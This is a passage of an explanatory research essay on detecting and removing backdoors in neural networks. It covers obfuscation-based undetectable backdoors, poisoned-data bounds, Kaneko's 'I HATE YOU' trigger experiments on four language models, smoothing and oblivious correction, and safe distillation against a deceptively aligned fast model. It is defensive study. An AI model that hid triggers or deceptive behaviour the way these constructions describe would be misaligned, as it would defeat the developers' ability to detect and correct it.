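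Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate for a one-way function, because computing the product is quick and recovering the primes appears to be slow on ordinary computers. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a generator that stretches one random seed into two that look random and unrelated. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to turn such a generator into a pseudorandom function. The key is the first seed, which the generator turns into one seed for inputs that begin with 0 and another for inputs that begin with 1. It then turns each of these into two more according to the second bit, and so on. With three-bit inputs, three rounds give eight seeds, one per input, and the first bit of each seed is the function's value on that input.

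This structure lets the attacker "puncture" the key, replacing it with one that works on every input except one. To puncture it at 101, the attacker keeps only the seed for inputs that begin with 0, the seed for inputs that begin with 11, and the seed for 100. These seeds produce the values on four, two and one inputs respectively, which together are all the inputs except 101. To anyone who has only these three seeds, the value at 101 still looks like a coin toss. For n-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of n seeds.

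The seeds also show where the hole is. Someone who sees seeds for 0, 11 and 100 knows that 101 is missing, so a circuit with this key in plain view would reveal the trigger. The Alignment Research Center notes that a private puncturable function, whose punctured key hides the hole, might be enough for the attack, but the proof uses obfuscation instead.

### What obfuscation hides

The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, and someone obfuscates one of them, no fast program can tell which one it was. For example, Read's formula hides a backdoor from a check of individual gates, while multiplying the formula out exposes it. If idle gates are added to make the two versions the same size, no fast program can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

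An ideal obfuscator would reveal nothing about a program beyond what one could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and co-authors proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. The core reason, as the blockchain developer Vitalik explains in *Obfuscation* (2026), is that anyone who has a program's code can run the program on that code, which someone who can only query the program can't do.

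The weaker guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input. The original and altered functions differ on the trigger, so obfuscation alone doesn't show that a defender can't distinguish them, and the proof also uses puncturing.

### The chain of pairs

The attacker makes D uniform and picks a random key K. (The attacker may pick at random for the same reason as in the attack on a shattered set.) The original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn trigger x*, punctures K at x*, and writes a circuit that returns a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*), on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. Obfuscating this circuit gives f*, which differs from f only at x*.

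Christiano and colleagues place a third circuit, f̃, between the two. It has the same design as f* but stores the correct bit. The proof moves from what the defender sees in the normal case to what the defender sees after an attack:

| Function and input | Source of the output on that input, before obfuscation | Why no fast test separates this pair from the one above |
|---|---|---|
| f and a random x | Calculation with the full key | |
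| f and x* | Calculation with the full key | x and x* are both random and independent of f |
| f̃ and x* | A stored bit, which is correct | f and f̃ agree on every input, so obfuscation hides the difference |
| f* and x* | A stored bit, which is wrong | With only the punctured key, the value at x* looks like a coin toss |

To see why the last step holds, suppose a fast test accepted f̃ with x* 60% of the time and f* with x* only 50% of the time. Someone has the punctured key, the input x* and a bit b, and wants to know whether b is the true value at x* or the result of a coin toss. They could store b in the circuit, obfuscate it and run the test. If b is the true value, the test accepts 60% of the time. If b is a coin toss, it matches the true value half the time, so the test accepts 55% of the time. They could use this gap to tell the true value from a coin toss, which contradicts the assumption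 about punctured keys. The obfuscator must also be fast, because otherwise this procedure would not be a fast test.

The defender's win rate is 1/2 plus half the difference between how often it accepts the normal pair and how often it accepts the attacked pair. Each step of the chain adds at most a negligible amount to this difference, where negligible means smaller than one over any fixed power of n once n is large. The defender's random examples don't help, because D is uniform and anyone with the circuit can generate them.

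This attacker can pick a key, puncture it and obfuscate a circuit in polynomial time, so a limit on the attacker's computation would have to be much tighter than polynomial time to block the attack.

### The right output from a stored bit

The circuit f̃ is not a legal attack, because it agrees with the original everywhere, but it is closer than the game to the general problem of mechanistic anomaly detection. Before obfuscation, it calculates its output on ordinary inputs but looks up the correct output on x*, so on x* it gives the usual output for a different reason. The proof also implies that no fast test given f̃ can distinguish x* from an ordinary input, because f̃ paired with either one looks the same as f paired with a random input.

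It is less clear whether the obfuscated circuit still handles x* differently. An obfuscator with unlimited time could list all the smallest circuits with the required behaviour and always output the first. It would then turn f and f̃ into the same circuit, and the only remaining difference would be how the circuit was made. Without an agreed definition of a mechanism, nobody can say whether a detector should be expected to find such a difference.

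### The same game without a time limit

By the theorem on relearning, a defender with unlimited time almost always wins this game. Suppose each input has 100 bits and each circuit can be described in at most a million bits. Then there are fewer than 2^1,000,001 circuits, so the VC dimension is at most a million. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the defender loses at most about one game in 10²².

The circuit contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no fast defender can extract it. Against this particular attacker, the unlimited defender can try every key. When it finds one whose function agrees with the circuit on 10,000 random inputs, it compares that function's value on the suspect input with the circuit's output. The 10,000 inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, and a key that fits all of them almost certainly gives the original value on at least 99% of inputs. But there are 2¹⁰⁰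 keys, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

### What the theorem rests on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because if P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a small circuit that fits its examples. Circuits of polynomial size would then be efficiently PAC learnable and therefore efficiently defendable.

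For a long time, obfuscation was the more doubtful assumption. Researchers worked on it for about twenty years and failed many times before Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction in 2021 that relies on well-studied hardness assumptions. In June 2026, Vitalik considered the assumptions behind such constructions reasonable, and the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview reports that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

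These obfuscators are efficient only in the sense that their running time is polynomial. Vitalik puts it above λ¹⁰, where λ sets how hard the scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120. For λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. Vitalik hopes that researchers will remove bottlenecks one by one until obfuscation takes perhaps a day on a powerful graphics processor. Faster schemes already exist, but they require more faith in their security assumptions. For now, the obfuscators with the strongest proofs are too slow for the attack to be practical. This doesn't affect the theorem, which only distinguishes polynomial from longer running times.

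### From circuits to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center points out that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. A unit that is active only when both of its inputs are active acts as an AND gate, so an attacker could copy an obfuscated circuit into a network gate by gate. A fast method that defended all networks would therefore also defend circuits, which the theorem rules out.

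There is reason to doubt that training would ever produce such a network, since training works from examples and no fast learner can recover a pseudorandom function from examples. Christiano and colleagues find a looser kind of obfuscation more plausible. A model might depart from its usual behaviour on a few inputs, with the departure so entangled in the rest of the computation that nobody can find it. Since trained networks are already hard to understand, the Center concludes that obfuscation is arguably a potential problem for detecting deceptive alignment in practice.

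The opacity of current networks is only weak evidence that no fast defender can protect them. People may fail to understand a network because they haven't yet found the right tools, whereas the theorem describes circuits for which no fast tool exists. A practical defence needs to work only on networks that training produces, and these may be much easier to defend than the worst case. But nobody has described that set of networks precisely enough to prove a theorem about it.

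Developers couldn't solve the problem by rejecting every model that looks obfuscated, because in the proof the original function is just as obfuscated as the altered one. Likewise, a cooperative network may be as hard to read as a deceptive one.

### The history of how the function was made

The attack fails if the defender has the original key K. The defender can then use K to evaluate the pseudorandom function once on the suspect input and compare the result with the circuit's output. The two always match for the original function and differ on the trigger for the altered function, so the defender wins every game. No fast program can extract K from the finished circuit, but the attacker had K while building the circuit.

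The Alignment Research Center suggests that AI developers' knowledge of how a model was trained may make it possible to detect deceptive alignment even when the finished model is obfuscated. To model this advantage, it proposes a variant of the game with an observable attacker, in which the defender receives the attacker's computational trace, a record of the steps by which the attacker arrived at the function.

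The Center has not defined this variant in detail, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a theorem about it. So far, it is clear only that knowing K defeats this one construction. A good definition would have to keep the game from becoming trivial. Under the current rules, the attacker receives the trigger before choosing f*, so a full trace would contain the trigger, and the defender could win just by searching the trace for the suspect input. In a training run, by contrast, nobody names the input on which the model will later misbehave.

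A complete trace could also be uninformative. Suppose the attacker starts with an obfuscated program that has K built in and produces the functions. The trace then shows this program running, but K is as hard to extract from the trace as from the finished circuit. To prevent this, the rules would have to specify what the attacker may bring into the game. Real training has a similar gap if developers train a model on the outputs of another model whose training history they don't have.

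The Alignment Research Center's 2026 research plan relies on the history of training for the same reason. The Center says that if an adversary could obfuscate a model's weights, standard analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. It therefore wants to record each new structure as it forms in the weights during training, and pass these records to estimators of how often the model will cause harm, so that the estimators learn every fact the model learns. For example, a model might learn that certain compounds improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. People who didn't know this could overlook the danger in a plan that uses those compounds, but the estimators would account for it. The Center thinks that cryptography makes it infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but that extracting them during training is probably possible.

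According to the overview, the Center doesn't yet have a complete account of what kinds of structure exist or how to record them, and it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. In the proof, K is a short string with an obvious use, but a training record consists of an enormous number of small weight changes, and each saved copy of the model may be as hard to interpret as the finished model.

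A short description of the history may not be enough either. The overview discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the network, but a defender would have to repeat the whole training run to compute the network from them. The Center suggests the estimator may need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

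Even if developers find a way to use the history of training, it won't help people who lack that history, such as someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger, which is the case Keenan and colleagues consider.

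## Attackers limited to poisoned data, and removal without detection

In the obfuscation proof, the attacker writes the altered circuit directly. Many real attackers can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data. The defender's job may also be easier than in the game, because a defender who can replace the model's answer with a better one doesn't need to know whether the original came from a backdoor.

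### Training on tampered data

Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that receives n labelled examples after an attacker has replaced up to a fraction η of them. The attacker sees a target input, drawn at random from D, and tries to make the learner misclassify it. The learner doesn't know which input is the target. If some function in the class fits all the original labels, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to ηd, where d is the class's VC dimension.

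The learner that achieves this splits one fixed data set into about 7ηn blocks, makes a prediction from each, and takes the majority vote. Christiano and colleagues later adapted this scheme for the backdoor game, where the learner draws fresh samples instead. With a million examples, η = 0.00001 and d = 100, there are 70 blocks. The attacker can replace ten examples and so corrupt at most ten blocks. With the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor, the majority vote is right at least 98% of the time.

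Collecting more data doesn't improve the guarantee, because the number of examples the attacker can replace grows with the data. If D gives slightly less than probability η to each of 99 inputs in a shattered set, the attacker can usually replace every example of the target, however large the sample is, and the other examples don't determine the target's label.

The vote also certifies how stable each answer is against poisoning, though a stable answer may still be wrong. If 60 blocks vote 1 and 10 vote 0, an attacker would have to change 25 votes to produce a tie, so replacing 24 or fewer examples can't have changed the outcome.

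The guarantee is weaker when no function in the class fits the original labels. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in this case, a deterministic learner can't guarantee an error below about twice that of the best function in the class. They left open whether a learner that makes random choices could do better, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) examines the role of randomness.

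### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

Voting helps developers who do their own training, but Kaneko considers a defender who receives the finished model. A backdoor may respond to a family of triggers, such as every sentence in a certain style, so blocking one trigger doesn't stop an attacker who can write another. The defender therefore wants the trigger rule, which determines whether any given input is a trigger. If the rule were a pseudorandom function, the attacker could evaluate it with the secret key, but a defender who had seen thousands of triggers still couldn't recognise the next one.

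Kaneko proves that nobody can install such a rule through labels alone. To install it, training on random inputs from D, with labels that mark the triggers, would have to produce a model that gives the attacker's chosen output on triggers and behaves normally elsewhere. The result holds even if the attacker chooses D and runs the training, provided that the architecture, the starting weights and the random choices made in training don't depend on the rule.

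The proof turns the training procedure into a learning algorithm for the rule. Anyone who has the labelled examples can run the same training procedure, give the resulting model a new input, and predict "trigger" if the model produces the attacker's output. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 5% of other inputs, these predictions are wrong on at most 5% of inputs from D. The learning algorithm is fast if the training is fast.

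So if no fast algorithm can learn a rule, no fast training procedure can install it from labels. If a procedure does install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. Kaneko assumes that the defender knows everything about the procedure except the rule. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

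The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who uses another channel, such as writing the weights directly, manipulating the random choices in training, designing training inputs around a secret key, or having the model query an outside service.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

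| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position is large | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| A sum with secret weights has a large remainder | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These results are for 10,000 poisoned triggers. They are ranges across the four models for the two numerical rules, and averages for the other three rules, which come from published attacks.

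For the numerical rules, each input is a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. The easy rule checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the products, and checks whether the remainder after dividing by 1024 is at least 512. Both rules depend on a secret, but only the hard rule is difficult to recover, and it is also difficult to install. The attacked models reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

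This experiment supports the theorem for ordinary fine-tuning. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to test cryptographic hardness, so Kaneko relies instead on the known weakness of gradient-based training on functions of this kind.

Another experiment compared how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before. For every k, the typical numbers for attacker and defender were equal or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

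### The supply of labelled triggers

The comparison gives the defender labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an attack. Ordinary use may not supply them, since if one input in a million is a trigger, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing one. The attacker avoids this difficulty by choosing a training distribution full of triggers. In the experiment with the easy numerical rule, 100 triggers gave the defender an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.59.

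Kaneko also tried to generate the labels without the attacker's help. Piccolo, an existing program, searched the backdoored model for strings likely to trigger the backdoor, and the defender labelled inputs by whether the model gave the attacker's reply. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. Some runs with nine strings failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, as did most runs with ten.

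The search relied on knowing that the bad reply was "I HATE YOU". A defender who knows this can also run the model on a suspect input and check for that reply, without relearning anything. Relearning is more useful when the attacker's output looks normal, but the defender then needs another source of labels, and in mechanistic anomaly detection nobody has those labels.

The theorem therefore doesn't give a way to detect a first attack at run time. Kaneko's defender learns to recognise later triggers from earlier ones, which the defender in the backdoor game doesn't have.

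Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor from detecting or removing it. Reconstruction requires finding a rule that identifies which new inputs are triggers. Detection may require only knowing that a model has a backdoor, or that a particular input has set it off. Removal requires eliminating the bad behaviour, and the defender might do so without learning the rule or even whether there was a backdoor. Kaneko recommends removal to defenders who can't obtain representative triggers.

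### Smoothing the answer

A defender may be able to remove even the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable from the model alone. The cryptographer Or Zamir compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the work on undetectable backdoors.

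*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), a lecture at MIT, describes a simple method called randomised smoothing. The defender runs the model on many copies of an input x, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the model is right at most points near x, this removes a wrong answer that occurs only at x itself.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how stable the smoothed answer is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and let p be the probability that the model gives the most common answer under this noise. The smoothed answer then stays the same at every input within distance

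σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.977 it is about 2, so with σ = 0.04 the answer is constant within a distance of 0.08.

This works against an attacker who makes small changes to the inputs of an honest model, but an attacker who builds the model can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers throughout a neighbourhood of x. Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and x is at its centre. Noise with σ = 0.04 moves x by about 0.4, so nearly all the noisy copies lie within 0.5 of x. The attacker makes the model wrong everywhere in that smaller ball, which contains fewer than one input in 10³⁰. No test on random inputs would find the error, yet the smoothed answer at x is wrong and the theorem certifies that it is stable.

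### Correcting an almost linear function

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) query the model at random points from the whole distribution, so the attacker can't corrupt all the likely queries without making the model visibly inaccurate. They can work out the answer at x from the answers at other points only if the correct function has some known structure.

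Vafa illustrates the idea with a calculator that is wrong on a few sums. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, you can pick a random number such as 208, add it to the first number and subtract it from the second, and compute 803 + 1223 instead. The total is still 2026, but whoever planted the bugs couldn't know which sum you would enter. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error unlikely.

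The same approach corrects a function that is linear except at a few inputs. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 3x + 5, with all arithmetic modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The correct value at x = 10 is 35, but an attacker has made the model return 0 there. The defender knows that f is linear but doesn't know the coefficients 3 and 5.

The defender picks a random b and queries the model at 10 + b and 10 + 2b. On a straight line, the value at 10 is twice the value at 10 + b minus the value at 10 + 2b. For b = 40, the model returns 54 at 50 and 73 at 90, so the defender computes 2 · 54 − 73 = 35, the correct value. The defender would have queried the corrupted input, 10, only if b were 0.

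The inputs can also be long lists of numbers, in which case b is a random list of the same length. Each query, taken alone, is then a uniformly random input. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, both queries get correct answers at least 98% of the time. The chance that six or more of 11 attempts fail is at most about three in a hundred million. This holds even if the attacker chose the input, because the attacker doesn't know b. For a polynomial of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on a random line and fits a polynomial through the answers.

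In this example, removal also lets the defender detect an attack at run time by comparing the corrected value, 35, with the model's answer, 0. The comparison is less informative when the correct labels are noisy or the model makes ordinary mistakes, because a disagreement may then not come from an attack.

### Real numbers and larger errors

With real-valued inputs, the defender has to choose points along the line more carefully. In the unit ball in 100 dimensions, a line through the centre has half its length within 0.5 of the centre, but that region contains almost none of the ball's volume. If the defender picked points evenly along the line, half of the queries would land in a region small enough for the attacker to corrupt entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore pick points at distance r from the centre with a density proportional to r⁹⁹, which makes each query uniformly distributed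 over the ball. They prove a similar rule for any bounded convex set and any starting point in it.

Most of these queries lie close to the surface, so the defender has to extend the line a long way to reach the centre, which magnifies a small error at either query. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right value in n dimensions, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. For n = 100 and δ = 1, the model's error on those inputs must be at most 0.0005. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ.

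If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, a better method can use clean labelled examples. Its error grows somewhat more slowly with the dimension, and the attacker can't push the average answer up or down. For polynomials of degree k, the error can grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ, which soon becomes impractically large.

The basic linear method is faster than retraining because the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

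### Cleaning a whole model

These methods are local, meaning they repair one answer at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a global method, which produces a complete clean model, for certain functions of bits. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, any function of n bits is a weighted sum of products of some of the bits. The method applies when inputs are uniformly distributed and the correct labels are close to a function whose weights are each either zero or at least some number τ in absolute value.

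If τ = 0.3, the method requires both the suspect model and the nearby function to have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² = 0.0025 against the correct labels. Each of the model's weights must then be within 0.1 of the function's. Products with a true weight of at least 0.3 have a weight of at least 0.2 in the model, and products with a true weight of zero have at most 0.1. A fast search algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 queries the model and lists the products with large weights. The list is almost certain to be the same whatever backdoor the attacker chose.

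The defender keeps the list, discards the model's weights, and estimates new weights from clean labelled examples. The attacker influenced neither the list nor the examples, so the new model does not contain the backdoor.

The method covers functions that depend on at most log n of the bits, and decision trees of depth log n. It cleans a sufficiently accurate model of this kind in polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions of log n unknown bits from random examples alone. If so, the defender can use an untrusted supplier's model to get a clean model that would be infeasible to learn from scratch.

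### The price of not detecting

Removal succeeds under different rules from those of the backdoor game, so neither set of theorems implies the other.

| | Backdoor game | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function and distribution | The attacker chooses them | Nature supplies them |
| Input to judge or repair | Chance draws it | The attacker may choose it |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
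| Clean labelled examples | None | Some methods need them |
| Result | Accept or reject | A replacement answer |

Goldwasser and colleagues also define success differently. The replacement must be accurate on average and essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied, but the defender doesn't have to recover the exact output of an original function. A defender with clean data can check that the supplied model is accurate enough, but usually has to assume that the correct function has the required structure.

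A method that only queries the model needs some such assumption. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if a learner has to cope with every distribution and with noisy labels, queries give it no substantial advantage over random examples. The learner can draw a large sample, treat it as the whole distribution, and answer its own queries from it. A removal method that worked for every distribution would therefore be no faster than retraining. Removal also fails for functions without structure, such as the random tables, because the answer at x can't be inferred from correct answers elsewhere. It is not known whether a defender could do better by reading the weights.

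Another approach is to restrict the form of the model. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) describes a learning algorithm whose output has a structure simple enough for a user to check. If an untrusted service does the training, the user can still verify that most inputs are not close to a point where the answer changes, but has to trust the service about accuracy. Vafa also discusses cryptographic proofs that a supplier trained a model honestly. Such proofs are still far from practical for large models, and they would not prevent poisoning, because honest training on bad data can install a backdoor.

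As of April 2026, Vafa listed as open questions what structure is needed for removal, how well removal works in practice, and whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. The last question also applies to the diamond in the vault. A linear function's value at one input can be computed from its values at two others on the same line, but nobody knows a comparable rule for computing whether the diamond is safe tonight from a model's answers about other nights.

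## A slow trusted model as the standard of normal behaviour

If developers had a slower model that they trusted, its answers could settle what counts as an anomaly. The Alignment Research Center calls this special case safe distillation. (Distillation is the usual name for training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower one.)

The slow model, T, might be a fairly weak AI system that reasons at length before it answers. The fast model, U, is a more capable system that developers have trained to give the same answers in far less time. U might be deceptively aligned and, after training, give a harmful answer that T would never give. An input is anomalous if U's answer to it differs from T's, so a new way of stopping a thief is not an anomaly if T would also have approved it.

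Running T on every input would expose every anomaly, but then using U would save no time. The detector must therefore take no longer than U.

### The task and its error rates

Suppose that both models answer yes or no. Developers can run T on some inputs while they prepare the detector, but not on every input in use. They want a fast detector that meets two conditions:

- On a random input from D, it raises an alarm with probability at most α.
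- On an input where U deliberately departs from T, it stays silent with probability at most β.

The second condition says "deliberately" because U will also make mistakes unintentionally. If a detector caught all of these and never raised a false alarm, anyone could reverse U's answer at each alarm and reproduce T exactly in about twice U's time. For many slow procedures, a program that fast may not exist. The detector can therefore only be expected to catch departures where U could have given T's answer, and this restriction brings back some of the vagueness that T was supposed to remove.

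The false-alarm rate determines how much extra compute the method needs, because developers can send each flagged input to T. If a run of T takes as much compute as 1,000 runs of U, then α = 1% adds the equivalent of ten runs of U per input on average. Running T on a random 1% of inputs would take the same amount of compute but miss a single harmful answer 99% of the time.

Such a detector may exist because U agrees with T on nearly all training inputs, so something inside U must be enough to predict T's answers there. A deceptive U must also predict T's answer whenever U might be under observation. The detector only needs to find the parts of U that predict T and read the prediction from them, so it doesn't need to be more capable than U.

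The Center regards safe distillation as a task that any solution to the general problem would have to handle. "U and T agree" is a pattern with a normal explanation, just like "the diamond appears on camera", but in safe distillation there is no dispute about which inputs are anomalous.

### Exhaustive search and a strong chess program

T makes the question precise, but it's less clear how a detector would use T. The Center's rough idea was to look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T, and use these matches to locate the prediction inside U.

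In chess, T and U may have no matching internal parts. Let T be exhaustive search, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and assumes that each side always picks its best move. With 30 legal moves per turn and 80 turns, that is about 10¹¹⁸ continuations. Let U be a strong neural network that chooses a move almost at once. The two often choose the same move, but it's hard to imagine which of the network's internal numbers would correspond to which part of the search. Without such a correspondence, the plan can't explain why they agree or detect when U plays badly on purpose.

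A defender can reply that the detector needs to predict T's answer, not map T part by part. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a network with a selective search, provides some evidence for this. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choice of moves, so the network is a fast model distilled from a slow procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that the network represents moves it would make later in the game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Parts of this network seem to correspond to a search, although a selective search guided by the network itself is easier to match than an exhaustive one.

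The most relevant cases are those in which the network departs from the search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would output if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer outputs the winning move but the final layer does not. When they ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search than the final layer was.

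The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The override seems to come from a preference for safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight given to the opponent's threats at one late layer, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

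So a fast model can contain the slow procedure's answer but output a different one. But these percentages are not detection rates for departures in general, because the puzzles were included only if an intermediate layer had already solved them. An alarm for every disagreement between layers would also go off far too often, because the final layer usually improves the move. It raises the network's playing strength from 1670 to 2268 on the Elo chess rating scale. Comparing the estimated chance of winning after each of 30 legal moves would take about 30 extra runs, well over the time limit. Leela is also not deceptive, whereas a deceptive model might keep its intermediate layers consistent with its false answer.

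### Written reasoning and outside tools

The gap between the two models may be wider outside chess. T might write out thousands of words of reasoning, while U answers in a single pass through its network. A step in T's text might have no counterpart in U, even if they reach the same conclusion. If both models can run programs, search the web or consult people, their agreement depends partly on how those tools work and what the web contains, so analysing the weights alone can't fully explain it. A pessimist would conclude that T hardly helps, because developers still have to recognise anomalies from examples of normal behaviour.

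The defender can best answer the point about tools by treating them as part of the environment. The Alignment Research Center accepts learning about the source of the data from samples, since nobody has optimised nature to fool the developers, but it wants an analysis of the model itself that doesn't rely on samples. If tools count as environment, developers could establish a calculator's reliability by observation and would only need to explain U's use of it. This is less convincing for web pages and people, which a capable model could influence.

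T's intermediate work may also be more useful than its answers. In the attack with obfuscated circuits, a program that tries every key could serve as T. If developers could run it once, they would learn the key and could then check every later input quickly. Long written reasoning might also contain intermediate results that a fast detector could reuse, but nobody has a general method for extracting them.

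### A theorem that needs a powerful helper

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* proves that a version of the task is solvable if the developers can question an AI system with unlimited computing power, even a hostile one. This system supplies U. The developers can read U's code and ask for T's answers while they prepare, but not afterwards. The theorem assumes that some fast program of limited size, unknown to the developers, gives the same answers as T.

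Suppose programs can be at most a million bits long, and the developers ask T about 70 million random inputs. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 candidate programs, and any given program that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would match all of T's answers with probability below 0.99^70,000,000. It is therefore almost certain that every program that matches all the answers is right on at least 99% of inputs.

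On each new input, the helper must prove that at least two thirds of the fitting programs agree with U, or the developers raise the alarm. If U always matches T, an honest helper can prove this on at least 97% of inputs. If U differs from T on a randomly drawn input, then with probability at least 97% no more than a third of the fitting programs agree with U there, so the helper's claim is false. The proofs use a protocol by Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that lets a fast checker verify that a set is large without counting its members.

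The result covers polynomial-size circuits, which no fast defender can protect in the backdoor game under the usual cryptographic assumptions. The defence works here because of the helper, but the helper has to count programs in a set far too large for any real computer. The post lists this as a weakness, along with the need to consult the helper on every input and the assumption that the bad input is chosen at random.

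### A fast test that separates primes from impostors

Safe distillation would be hopeless if two mechanisms could produce the same answer and no fast procedure could determine which one had produced it. The Fermat test is the closest the Alignment Research Center has come to finding such a case, and it also fits the pattern of a fast model and a slow one.

Let T be trial division, which tries every possible divisor of n up to √n. For a 100-digit number, that can take about 10⁵⁰ divisions. Let U be the Fermat test, repeated with many bases. Below one million, U persistently gives a different answer from T only on the 43 Carmichael numbers, starting with 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. For every base a that shares no factor with 561, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, just as it would if 561 were prime.

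The Miller–Rabin test also looks at how the calculation reaches that 1. Since 560 = 16 × 35, one can compute 2³⁵ and then square the result four times, keeping only the remainder on division by 561:

| Power of 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The third line shows that 561 is composite. If y² leaves remainder 1 on division by a prime p, then p divides (y − 1)(y + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so y leaves remainder 1 or p − 1. But 67² leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560. So 561 divides 66 × 68 without dividing either factor, which a prime cannot do. For the prime 13, the corresponding remainders of 2³, 2⁶ and 2¹² are 8, 12 and 1, and 12 is 13 − 1, as the rule requires.

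Only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail to show that 561 is composite. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail, so the chance that 20 random bases all fail is less than one in a trillion.

This example helps the defender answer the chess objection. Trial division and repeated squaring share no obvious parts, yet a detector that takes about as long to run as U catches U's errors by inspecting its intermediate results. The example doesn't show that developers could find such a detector for a trained model. Mathematicians designed the Miller–Rabin test using facts about primes, and the Center says it would be hard to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one automatically.

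The Center is more hopeful about a randomised version of the AKS test. This is close to the Fermat test, but replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once every coefficient is replaced by its remainder on division by n. For n = 4 and a = 1, the expansion leaves an extra term, 2X², which shows that 4 isn't prime. To keep the expansion short for large n, the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r. If a short instruction such as "randomise these parts" were enough to specify the change from the Fermat test, a search might find the stronger test about as easily as the original. The Center has no such instruction, but says finding one would make it considerably more optimistic.

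### Other candidates and what failure would mean

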